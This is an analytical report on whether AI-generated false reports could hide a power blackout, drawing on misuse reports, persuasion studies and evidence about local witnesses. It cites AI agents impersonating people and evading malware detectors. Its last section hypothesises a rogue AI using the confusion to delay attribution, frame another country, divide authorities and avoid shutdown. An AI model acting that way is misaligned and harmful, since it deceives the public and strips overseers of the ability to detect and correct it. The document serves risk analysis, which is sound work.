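Generative AI has reduced the work of writing false reports more than any other part of the task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the maker of the AI model Claude, describes one person in rural Bangladesh who used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to order invented news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. In Kenya, somebody ordered posts 50 at a time, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. At that rate, 4,000 fabricated outage reports would take 80 requests.

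China's government could already produce far more than this with its own employees, so AI makes the biggest difference to people who have none.

But each post also needs an account, and AI helps less with that. According to Anthropic, a Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its software made each one behave like a real user's for a while before using it, and kept changing its internet address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against a Japanese politician that, by its own count, lost almost 200 accounts in the first few days. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that during the Iran war of 2026, X found a man in Pakistan posting AI war videos from 31 hacked and renamed accounts. That is far fewer than the several thousand in the invented province. People do ask AI for help with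 running accounts too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mentions requests for code that would log in automatically and manage activity on several platforms.

### Wording, language and local detail

Readers saw through the mass denial of #DCblackout because hundreds of accounts posted the same sentences. A language model can word each post differently. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that software for detecting coordinated accounts generally looks for behaviour too similar to be independent, and that AI can vary the slang, profile pictures and posting times.

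In practice, operators are often careless. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, partly because they all ran on the same infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, the sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Another operator, whose content praised Russia, asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI found that somebody had deleted the dashes from one article on a Ghanaian website and left the text garbled. Investigators can therefore still find shared timing and servers when the wording no longer helps, but a newspaper or a neighbouring governor usually can't see that evidence.

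AI also removes many of the language mistakes that used to give foreigners away. The French agency's network published in about 20 languages. In a separate case, someone working for Chinese interests who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they came in. The same method could add a street name and the nearest substation's name to each false outage report. These details would make the reports more convincing to a distant reader but easier to disprove, because a dispatcher can check a named substation in a minute.

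Researchers disagree about whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one team that found messages matched to people's personalities significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. These findings have little bearing on street names, which make the writer look like a witness no matter who is reading.

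### Officials, witnesses and conversations

AI can also imitate particular people or invent witnesses, as several operations in Anthropic's report did. One, which the company linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, made videos of AI-generated people who spoke Persian and looked like ordinary Iranians. An Iranian state operator wrote messages in the official voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson, and a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic forged defence ministry documents from original design files.

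Anthropic does not show how many people these forgeries fooled. In a blackout, a cloned voice might do more damage over the phone than on social media, because control room operators act on a few calls from people they know. If the phones still worked, an engineer could discover the fraud by hanging up and calling the colleague back on their usual number.

A reporter who doubts a supposed witness can ask a question, such as whether the traffic lights on the corner are working. Older bots could not answer, and a person running a thousand accounts would not have had time. AI can answer with little human effort. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes more than 100 fake accounts for which Claude decided how to engage with other users. In the MEK-linked operation, an AI agent studied about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copied his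 style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. It also sent an invented breaking news headline to more than 30 of them at once. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had used fake identities to pressure a real person.

A plausible answer about the traffic lights is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Asking about them still helps if the reporter knows the right answer from another source.

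### Many agents working together

Schroeder and colleagues expect these abilities to be combined in malicious AI swarms, which they define as groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. After the MH17 crash, propagandists watched which explanation caught on. A swarm could do the same with thousands of variants during a blackout. If a story about hackers spread better than one about planned maintenance, the swarm could switch to it within minutes.

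Some of the #DCblackout accounts were only hours old, but a swarm of AI agents could build up its accounts long before a blackout. An agent that had spent a year complaining about parking in a coastal town would look like a resident on the night of the blackout, and real residents might already follow it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that readers treat agreement among such accounts as many independent opinions and overestimate its value as evidence.

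This is partly a forecast. The components exist, but according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are widely deployed. In many of the operations Anthropic found, people chose the message and designed the routines that used AI. Such an operation would be enough for one evening of false outage reports. A swarm's ability to change its own plans would matter more in a campaign lasting months.

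### Telling AI material from real material

People cannot reliably recognise AI material by looking at it. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human than those written by people. People also commonly mistake real material for fake. Many viewers took the real Romney video for a deepfake, even without a warning.

Detection software could help, but only if the liar can't use it too. Imagine 10 genuine videos of the dark province among 190 made by AI, and a detector that judges 90% of each kind correctly. It would pass 9 genuine videos and 19 fakes, so about a third of the remaining videos would be genuine, compared with 5% before. A liar with the same detector could test fakes before posting them and post only ones that pass. If all 190 were chosen this way, the genuine share would fall back to about 5%, and the detector would still reject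 one genuine video. Hackers already use this method. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt the software until the products no longer did.

Even a perfect detector of AI images would pass a genuine photograph of a different blackout. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) pointed out that fact-checkers struggled more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. People still misuse real footage now that AI video is common. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza that supporters of Iran's government passed off as Iranian strikes on Israel. When users asked Grok about it, the chatbot wrongly identified it as recent footage from Tehran.

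### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot when they cannot tell whether something is real. In the first three days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users tagged Grok with questions about the war in more than 100,000 posts, according to the DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation (Michigan Public, 2025). That is about 1,400 posts an hour.

An AI-made video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views during the 2025 Israel-Iran war, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that Grok first described the video as probably showing real missile damage in Tel Aviv, then as probably showing an airport in Tehran. Euronews also found three other AI-made videos that Grok had labelled authentic. Mother Jones (2026) reported that Grok was again identifying AI-made footage as real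 during the 2026 war.

The opposite error, dismissing new footage as old, would be more useful to someone trying to hide a blackout. In March 2026 a user asked Grok when and where footage of an attack on an Iranian school was filmed. Grok answered that the video was from Pakistan in 2014, then gave two other answers that contradicted this one, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. If a chatbot told a minister that tonight's video of dark streets was several years old, the minister would be getting a false denial that nobody had planned.

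Other chatbots make such mistakes too. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Google's Gemini neutral questions about the claims it was investigating, just before it published its own articles. It found multiple errors, including AI-generated political banners that a chatbot called real. The claims were suspicious and often probably had no published correction for the chatbot to find, so the results would exaggerate how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary questions. But people would be asking this kind of question in the first hour of a blackout.

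Chatbots also make sources less independent. If a thousand people ask the same chatbot about the province and repeat its answer, their reports all come from one source. A liar could try to influence the chatbot's answers. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. The articles could affect a model only after its developer retrained it, and most blackouts end within hours or days, so this method would rarely help hide a sudden one. A chatbot that searches the web while it answers could pick up false outage reports much sooner.

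### How many people see it

AI companies' reports on the misuse they detect mostly describe campaigns that produced a lot of material but reached few people. Anthropic and OpenAI rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. Across five of the nine operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, output had little to do with reach.

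| Operation | What it produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Four |

The radio station reached the most people because it already had listeners. Most of the content Anthropic found in the nine operations attracted little or no real engagement.

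OpenAI found that a user linked to a Russian propaganda network had generated seven posts with one request, six of which appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts at the same time, so the difference in views was probably due to the accounts' audiences. In the Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician, no YouTube video had more than four views. An operation that OpenAI described in June 2026 was also in Category One.

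One fake expert was more successful than most of these fake crowds. "Dr Manuel Godsin" supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he existed. His name appeared on 53 online articles, some in established African newspapers. An invented grid engineer quoted in three newspapers might confuse the public about a blackout more than several thousand invented residents would.

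These reports are biased because a company can describe only the operations it catches. Anthropic says it stopped several before they could find an audience, and it cannot directly follow material that leaves its service. A successful operation that ran a model on its own computers would not appear in the reports. The fake airport had 6.8 million views during a war, but most of these campaigns were about politics, and people can ignore a political post more easily than news of a power failure.

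### Persuading one person

AI is much better at changing minds in conversation than these figures might suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

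The advantage seems to come from quantity. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it performed the same as debaters who had trained against the AI. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could barely tell when they were reading falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05.

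A fake resident who exchanged messages with a journalist or a duty officer for 15 minutes might therefore be very convincing. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but someone who wants to delay help for one night doesn't need it to last. However, the participants were giving opinions about policies, while a duty officer asks a factual question that a call to a substation can settle.

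These results are harder to apply to a crowded feed. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Someone scrolling through outage reports gives each one a few seconds, and a 50-word post has no room for the extra claims that gave AI its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to influence a large public.

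### Does more supply make a difference?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that if people learned that much of what they read may come from machines, they would trust platforms and other users even less, and many would withdraw into private groups or stop taking part. They add that some propagandists might welcome exposure because it would spread as much confusion as a successful lie. They present these claims as conditional and note opposing trends, such as greater reliance on verified news outlets. Jeremy Carrasco, an expert on AI content interviewed by Mother Jones, is less cautious and thinks people who see enough convincing fakes start to doubt everything, including real footage. The experiments with warnings about deepfakes support a weaker version of his claim.

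Simon, Altay and Mercier consider such fears overblown. They argue that producing more misinformation will spread more of it only if it is scarce or people want more than they can already find, and they see no evidence of either. False stories cost little to produce and were plentiful before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. Most went to a small group of very active users, who tended to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. AI does not give people more time to read. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay concluded that the large effects many had predicted for the 2024 elections had not happened.

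The two sides can read the same evidence differently. During the American election of 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's posts there, and the posts had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. To Schroeder and colleagues, this shows the limits of campaigns that people run by hand. It fits the other argument at least as well, since the agency had plenty of posts but too few people read them.

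Simon, Altay and Mercier based their argument mostly on wealthy democracies in ordinary times. In the first hour of a blackout, both of their conditions might be met, because millions of people want news of the province at once and only a few hundred residents can send any. The 1,400 questions an hour to Grok suggest how strong that demand can be. Simon, Altay and Mercier also say that the content of a false story matters less than the broad narrative it supports, so old stories are enough. But an old story about another town doesn't meet the needs of a reader who wants to know about one town tonight, whereas AI can supply a false report for every town within minutes.

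But people in an emergency want true news. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite research finding that people turned to trustworthy outlets during the 2020 pandemic, and a reader who goes straight to the national broadcaster may never see the false reports. The shortage of real news also ends once the grid company and reporters publish what they know. In Spain, outsiders had internet measurements and official statements on the day of the blackout. AI-generated reports would therefore be most likely to hide a blackout in the first few hours, or for longer where the press is weak and the grid company says nothing.

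Readers' limited attention can also help someone hide a blackout. Simon, Altay and Mercier mainly consider whether people read and believe false stories, but flooding can succeed if readers simply give up before they reach a true one.

How likely false reports are to hide a real blackout depends mostly on which posts a platform shows. If 10,000 false reports each had 57 views, like the least popular post in OpenAI's comparison, they would total 570,000 views, fewer than four posts with 150,000 views each. A platform that favours large accounts would hide most of the false reports, but it would also hide most real reports from the province, because few residents have 600,000 followers.

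## Why is a blackout hard to deny to those living through it?

Even if a platform buried every real post from the invented province, the people living there would still know that the power was off, because their lights would be out and their fridges would have stopped humming. A resident who then saw a thousand photographs of lit kitchens would have little reason to change her mind. Even if she thought they were all genuine, those kitchens may have power while hers does not. If one of the posts claimed to come from her own street, she would know that its author was lying. False denials therefore make residents trust the liar less, but they don't have this effect on readers elsewhere who cannot see the street.

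A resident who loses power might wonder whether the fault is in her own house. But she can see from the window that the houses opposite are dark too, and a neighbour may ask whether her power is off as well.

### What a whole street knows

After that conversation, both neighbours know that the power is off, and each knows that the other knows. Philosophers and economists call something common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A blackout can become common knowledge on a street within minutes, because people can see one another standing in the dark.

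Common knowledge matters because people often act together only if they expect the others to act. Imagine that ten households each receive a private text message saying that their tap water is contaminated. They could share a water tanker, but it will come only if all ten pay. Each household thinks that any one of the other nine has a 90% chance of having read the message, so:

chance that all nine others know = 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

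If households will pay only when they think the plan is more likely than not to work, no tanker comes, even though all ten read the warning. If the power had failed instead and they wanted to share a generator, each household could see that the other nine houses were dark, so it wouldn't have to worry that some neighbors would stay out because they didn't know about the outage.

Common knowledge also makes it easier to contradict an official. Someone who suspects that the water is bad may keep quiet for fear of being the only one who thinks so. People in a blackout don't have that fear because they can see that their neighbors have lost power too.

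People can see a blackout for themselves only where they are, though. Residents of two blacked-out towns forty kilometres apart may not know that the other town has also lost power. If false denials persuade each town that the other still has power, both may wait for a local repair crew when they should be asking the government for help together.

### Iraqis near the air strikes

The best evidence that being close to events protects people from lies about them comes from war zones. In *The Problem of Factual Misinformation and Misperception in War*, the introduction to a book on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Silverman (2024) gave two reasons to expect this. He argued that people near the fighting have local information, so they depend less on partisan media, and that they have a strong motive to be accurate because a mistake could kill them. People far away can believe whatever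 suits their side with little risk to themselves.

In *Seeing is disbelieving*, Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher (2021) found evidence that people close to events are better at seeing through lies about them. They combined a survey of Iraqis with records of air strikes by the American-led coalition against the Islamic State (ISIL) in Iraq.

Silverman's book describes a 2016 survey that asked 3,500 Iraqis how far they agreed with two claims about coalition air strikes. The first was that the strikes mainly targeted the Popular Mobilization Forces, Shia-led militias nominally allied with the coalition. The second was that the strikes mainly helped ISIL. Silverman treats the first claim as false because Airwars, which tracks air campaigns, found only a few dozen credible reports of friendly fire among more than 10,000 strikes. Yet average agreement with each claim was about 2 on a scale from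 0 to 4.

In *Proximity to the Fighting and the Puncturing of Factual Bias in Iraq*, Silverman (2024) reports that living under ISIL and living near the strikes each significantly reduced belief in the false claims. About 21% of the people surveyed had lived under ISIL, in the areas where the vast majority of strikes fell.

Time spent under ISIL had a modest effect in one version of the analysis, reported in the book's appendix, *Expanded Discussion of Drone Strike Databases from Chapter 3* (Silverman, 2024). Each step up the scale of time spent under ISIL was associated with 0.12 points less agreement with the first claim and 0.13 points less with the second, so four steps would lower agreement by about half a point. People's opinion of the United States made more difference. Going three steps, from no confidence in it to a great deal, was associated with about one point less agreement with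 the first claim and 0.7 points less with the second.

This was not an experiment, so people who had lived under ISIL may have differed from other Iraqis for reasons unrelated to what they saw. The model controlled for factors including religion, education, news sources and views of ISIL, but it used only about 2,200 of the 3,500 people. Silverman also found no statistically clear relationship between time under ISIL and worries that the militias would punish or displace people, which is some evidence that these Iraqis had not simply formed a different opinion of the militias. The claim that strikes "mainly help" ISIL is partly a matter of opinion, so the result for the first claim is the better test of accuracy.

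Silverman describes a similar difference in Pakistan. Three active databases of American drone strikes there imply that the strikes killed between 3.7 and 4.6 militants for every civilian. Pakistanis widely believed that the strikes were indiscriminate, but people in the tribal areas where the missiles landed generally did not. Researchers could not run large surveys in those areas at the time, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence from Iraq.

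### Syrian refugees

Silverman's *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War* analyses another researcher's interviews with 179 Syrian refugees in Turkey. About 74% said they had been able to tell rumours from accurate information while they were in Syria. The interviewer also asked whether they had witnessed a battle, a beating or torture, and a killing. In Silverman's model, the chance that a refugee felt able to tell true from false rose from about 60% for those who had seen none of these to about 90% for those who had seen all three.

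Seeing violence seemed to matter more to refugees' confidence than suffering it. Their confidence had no statistically significant relationship with the number of ways in which combatants had harmed them or their families. But these models used only a little over 100 people, too few to rule out an effect, and the interviews measured how confident people were, not whether they were right.

The refugees' stories show how they checked. A man from Aleppo did not believe that there were bodies in a park near his home, so he went there and found them. Another refugee said that in Homs the regime killed demonstrators in a central square and sent trucks to remove their bodies, but he had learned of the massacre by the next morning.

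A blackout should be easier to judge than most events in a war. A family without power can see that the lights are off, while a family near an air strike can see what it hit but may have to guess the intended target. But several Syrians said they had learned to judge information over months or years of war, and one from Damascus said that people at the beginning could not distinguish fact from fiction. Residents in a blackout would know at once that the power was out, but they would usually have only hours to learn which sources to trust about everything else.

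### An earthquake that nobody felt

People notice a blackout immediately, as they do a nearby earthquake. The US Geological Survey (USGS) collects people's experiences of earthquakes through an online questionnaire, "Did You Feel It?". They report where they were, what the shaking felt like and whether objects fell, without having to estimate the magnitude or identify the fault that moved. USGS uses the answers to map how strong the shaking was in each place.

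On 4 December 2025, people in northern California received phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that its automatic warning system had misread data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications with the processing centres, the fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up local noise in a town. Because three of the five shared a source of error, together they provided weaker evidence of an earthquake than five independent instruments would have.

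In this case the telemetry was wrong, and witnesses could have corrected it. A café owner in Dayton told Phan (2025), in *USGS says Nevada quake report false after NorCal residents get alert*, that "we didn't feel anything". Several police agencies near the supposed epicentre also reported no shaking, according to Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025). If a person in Dayton had a 1 in 20 chance of missing such an earthquake, one honest report of no shaking would divide the odds of an earthquake by 20, and a second report from another building would divide them by 20 again.

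According to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025), the alerts arrived at 8:06 a.m. and USGS posted its cancellation at 8:45. There is no evidence that the "Did You Feel It?" questionnaire led to the correction, and USGS's explanation covers only the instruments and software. The questionnaire could have helped mainly through a lack of responses, because a real earthquake of this size near a town should bring many reports quickly, while people who felt nothing rarely go online to say so.

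People around San Francisco, about 180 miles from Dayton, could not tell from the lack of shaking around them whether the reported earthquake was real. A letter to USGS from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) said the alert had confused emergency managers as well as the public. If someone had instead denied a real earthquake in Dayton, people in San Francisco would have been too far away to notice the lie, but people in Dayton would have felt the shaking.

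### What a dark house does not show

People can tell that the power is off in their own home, but not how far the outage reaches, because a blown fuse in the street and the collapse of a national grid have the same effect indoors. They can narrow down the extent of the outage by checking whether places further away have power.

| What she observes | What this makes unlikely | What could still have failed |
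|---|---|---|
| None of her own switches has tripped | A fault in her wiring | Anything from the street's fuse to the whole grid |
| The houses opposite are dark | A fault in her home alone | A local cable, a substation or the whole grid |
| Traffic lights are out across town | A fault in her street alone | A substation or the whole grid |
| No glow comes from the next town | A fault in her town alone | A region or the whole country |

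Someone living through a blackout can check for a missing glow on the horizon only at night and in clear weather. The Iberian blackout began in daylight, when this check was impossible.

She can learn even less about the cause from her own experience. Colley (2026), in *When Misinformation Means the Difference Between Life and Death*, a review of Silverman's book, discusses why direct experience seems to protect people less well against falsehoods about climate change and COVID-19. Silverman suggests that this is because people feel the effects of extreme weather but cannot perceive what causes it. Similarly, the resident can feel the house getting cold without perceiving what went wrong on the grid.

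Any claim about how long the outage will last is a prediction, and Silverman excludes predictions from his theory because nobody can judge them true or false until later. A resident has more reason than an outsider to want the right answer, especially if someone in the house depends on medical equipment, but she is no better placed to reject a claim that the power will return within the hour.

Relying on personal experience can also lead people to reject true reports. One refugee told the interviewer that he had not believed the Syrian regime would close the only route between western and eastern Aleppo, but it did. If the resident's own lights came back at nine, she might dismiss a true report that the next town was still dark. People who leave can also lose the protection of seeing events for themselves. Colley notes that refugees who have fled the fighting may then be as easy to deceive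 as anyone else. Someone who drove out of the province on the first evening would have to ask others whether the power was back.

### Who notices from outside

Even if no resident posted anything, people outside the province would notice that something was wrong. Operators of neighbouring grids would see power flows on shared lines change within seconds. A bank would lose contact with hundreds of cash machines in the same province, and employers would find their branches offline. An airline would hear from its crews or the airport that it could not land passengers there.

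Relatives elsewhere would notice too. If only one in a hundred of the 800,000 homes had a relative elsewhere who tried to ring that evening, 8,000 people outside would have a personal reason to ask questions. One failed call is weak evidence, since the phone may be off. But someone who also can't reach her brother, the neighbours or the local hospital will become suspicious, however many strangers post that everything is fine.

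Most of these discoveries stay private at first. The bank may tell only its engineers, and the family may think the fault is on one phone line. Thousands of outsiders can therefore know that something has failed without it becoming common knowledge outside the province. A minister could remain uncertain while a dozen companies hold evidence they have not shared with one another or the government.

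### When the phone masts run down

Residents can tell outsiders what has happened as long as their phones have a signal. A mobile mast needs electricity, and many have batteries that take over when the mains fails. Roughly:

hours of service = usable energy in the battery ÷ power the mast draws

A mast with 10 kilowatt-hours of usable battery energy and equipment that draws 2.5 kilowatts would run for four hours. Actual times vary widely. Some masts have no backup, while others have a diesel generator that can run for as long as someone refuels it. Old or cold batteries hold less energy, and heavy traffic makes the equipment draw more power. Operators can extend the time by switching off some services, but a mast with a full battery is no use if the site that relays its traffic has already failed.

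Service therefore tends to fade over several hours, as it did in Portugal during the Iberian blackout. This affects honest witnesses much more than it does a liar whose computers are outside the blackout area. Suppose residents write 2,000 true posts in the first hour and the number halves every hour after that, while the liar publishes 4,000 false posts every hour. A third of the posts are true in the first hour, but only 125 out of 4,125, or 3%, are true in the fifth.

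Footage from the first hours stays online, but it shows only that the power was off when somebody filmed it. Later that night, a liar could stop denying the blackout and claim that it was over. Outsiders would find fake photographs of lit kitchens much more believable at that point, since power does come back, and the residents who could contradict the photographs would have no signal. A neighbouring governor who believed the claim might call back generators that were on their way to help.

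### Failures that people barely notice

Everything so far assumes a large and sudden loss of power in a populated place. Other failures give people much less to go on.

A shortage is easier to hide when the grid operator uses rolling cuts, switching off one area after another to save electricity. If a country has 12 zones and each loses power for two hours a day in turn, only one zone is dark at any moment. Most people who post that their lights are on will be telling the truth. Someone who wanted to hide the shortage would hardly need to add false posts to these true ones, and a report of a dark street might be out of date before anyone had checked it.

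In thinly populated areas, there are few witnesses and they often cannot see one another's windows. If each household had an independent 5% chance of getting word to someone who would pass it on, the chance that nobody succeeded would be:

40 households: 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

400 households: 0.95⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 800 million

If all the households relied on the same phone mast, though, their chances of getting a report out would not be independent. Once the mast's battery ran out, 400 households might be no more likely to be heard from than 40. An outsider might not find the silence strange if people in the valley seldom posted.

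Contaminated water can look, smell and taste normal. The tap still runs, and residents who fall ill may blame something they ate. A false denial could therefore deceive people inside the area as well as outside it. Residents would need a laboratory test to refute it, and the company that issued the denial may be the one most likely to have done that test. Even residents who had seen a true result could be unsure whether the others knew, like the ten households with the text message.

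A food shortage can develop too slowly for anyone to name the day it began. If deliveries to a town fell by 1% a day, they would be down by about a quarter after 30 days, but a shopper would see almost no difference from one visit to the next. Each shopper also sees only a few shops, and an empty shelf has ordinary explanations, such as a late lorry or a popular discount.

Some failures are easy to notice but look like everyday faults. If intruders caused 50 small outages in 50 towns over one evening, every affected household would know its power was off, but most would wrongly assume a local fuse had blown, even if nobody had lied to them. The grid companies might spot the pattern by comparing their records, but if each outage affected a different company, none would have much reason to ask the others.

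## What could an AI gain from days of confusion?

Nobody has publicly documented an AI system causing a blackout for its own purposes or hiding one behind false reports, so any account of what it could gain is hypothetical. Suppose an AI system pursues a goal its developers never intended, and they would switch it off if they found out. It may have caused the failure in the invented province, or it may only be exploiting a transformer that failed by itself. It doesn't have to be conscious or hostile, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue about dangerous AI in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Confusion benefits such a system if it makes the system's goal easier to reach.

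### Hidden events in writing about AI risk

Writers on AI risk have often imagined systems that control what people learn. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how systems trained to improve whatever people can measure might end up hiding problems instead of solving them. For example, an automated police service judged by the number of complaints could suppress them. He also imagined systems that seek influence and behave well until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. He expected such a failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A blackout could be the shock that starts it, but in his account nobody hides the shock. In a war game from later fiction about AI, drones let an enemy take a city and corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine, with no flood of contradictory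 reports.

Other researchers study epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the ways it produces, shares and judges reliable information. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) explored it through workshops. Its six imagined crises included a pandemic and an economic collapse, according to CSER, the Cambridge research centre that published it. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) described four newer ones. In one, a foreign power uses its control over digital technology to cripple essential services. In another, false reports help turn a few small but real bank thefts into a bank run, which is nearly the opposite of hiding a failure. None of the ten scenarios is about a concealed outage.

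*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why confusion could matter. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Sensing fails if information is distorted or late, and deciding fails if nobody can settle on a course of action. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, even if an AI gains none. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an engineering method of safety analysis to AI, lists among the causes both misleading information and information that arrives too fast for whoever has to act on it, the latter of which resembles flooding.

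*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a test, a set of four exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Fifty people, including current and former American officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, robots, and power and water systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it. The scenario had no flood of fabricated reports, so the exercises are evidence of what officials might want to do while they don't know the cause, but not of whether false reports could keep them from finding out.

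None of these works describes an AI hiding a power failure behind false reports, so the possible gains have to be worked out separately.

### Five possible gains

The first possible gain is a longer outage, through slower repairs and aid. This helps the AI only if it benefits from the outage, perhaps because its supervisors can't work. False reports would slow repairs only if they kept engineers from identifying the physical cause, which is difficult because engineers can inspect the equipment. They would slow aid only if they kept authorities outside the province from learning the outage's extent or likely duration, which is easier.

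The second possible gain is a delay in attribution. Investigators need to know who, if anyone, caused the blackout, as well as what broke, which is what engineers need to know. An AI that had caused it would benefit if investigators and anyone able to switch it off didn't know it was responsible. What residents believed would hardly matter. This gain could outlast the blackout, as the American government took two months to confirm that an attack had caused the 2015 outage in Ukraine.

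A delay in attribution could affect how people respond as well as when. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes measures like circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, and escalating measures against an AI that deliberately undermines human control. Responders have to work out which has happened before choosing a response, and the paper does not cover detection or verification.

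To get somebody else blamed, an AI would have to make a government believe one particular false cause, which would take more than noise. The RAND exercises suggest this could be valuable. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that they would have to act quickly to stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly do both. An AI that got China blamed would therefore turn two governments against each other when they needed to work together to contain it.

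Officials might even prefer a false culprit. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes an exercise in which the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of the model causing the trouble, so acting against the developer meant admitting the state's own failure. But an AI that spread stories about ten different culprits would make a government less likely to act against any one of them, so spreading contradictory stories is a poor way to frame someone.

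It would be better at dividing the authorities, which is the fourth gain. The officials who have to act together only need to disagree about the extent or the cause at the same time. Suppose five bodies must approve an emergency measure, and each has an 80% chance of having accepted the true explanation by midnight. If they make up their minds independently:

chance that all five accept it = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

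If each had a 95% chance, the figure would be 77%, so a little doubt in every office could delay the decision. In practice the five would call one another, which should help them agree sooner unless they were passing on the same false story. They might also disagree about how serious the event was. The European exercises raised the question of when AI-enabled cyberattacks go from a routine problem to a national crisis.

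Finally, the AI could use the time for something unrelated to electricity while officials are busy. This could work even if all four facts about the outage were public, as long as the people watching the AI did not notice the other activity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists computing power and money among the things that would help a power-seeking AI. But if the AI's developers discovered on the fourth day what it had been doing, and could switch it off and recover what it had taken, it would have gained little from the extra time. The delay matters most if the AI can use it to do something irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own argument, and three days of confusion would be an early step at most.

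An AI could benefit from false reports in these ways even if everyone knew the power was off, so these gains don't depend on the strong claim that a society could fail to notice a blackout.

### How long can a hospital wait?

The harm from a delay depends on what runs out during it. The Joint Commission's *Emergency Generator* explains that American hospitals must plan how to meet their needs for up to 96 hours, but do not have to store enough fuel to last that long. They can arrange for refills or run less equipment. Michigan requires enough fuel on site for at least 24 hours, according to MDLARA's *Emergency Fuel and Water Supply for Hospitals*. In some earthquake design categories, a national standard calls for 96 hours of stored fuel, but some local authorities allow less, as Dishel notes in *NFPA 110's Fuel Requirements Can Help Guide Backup Power Plan For Hospitals*.

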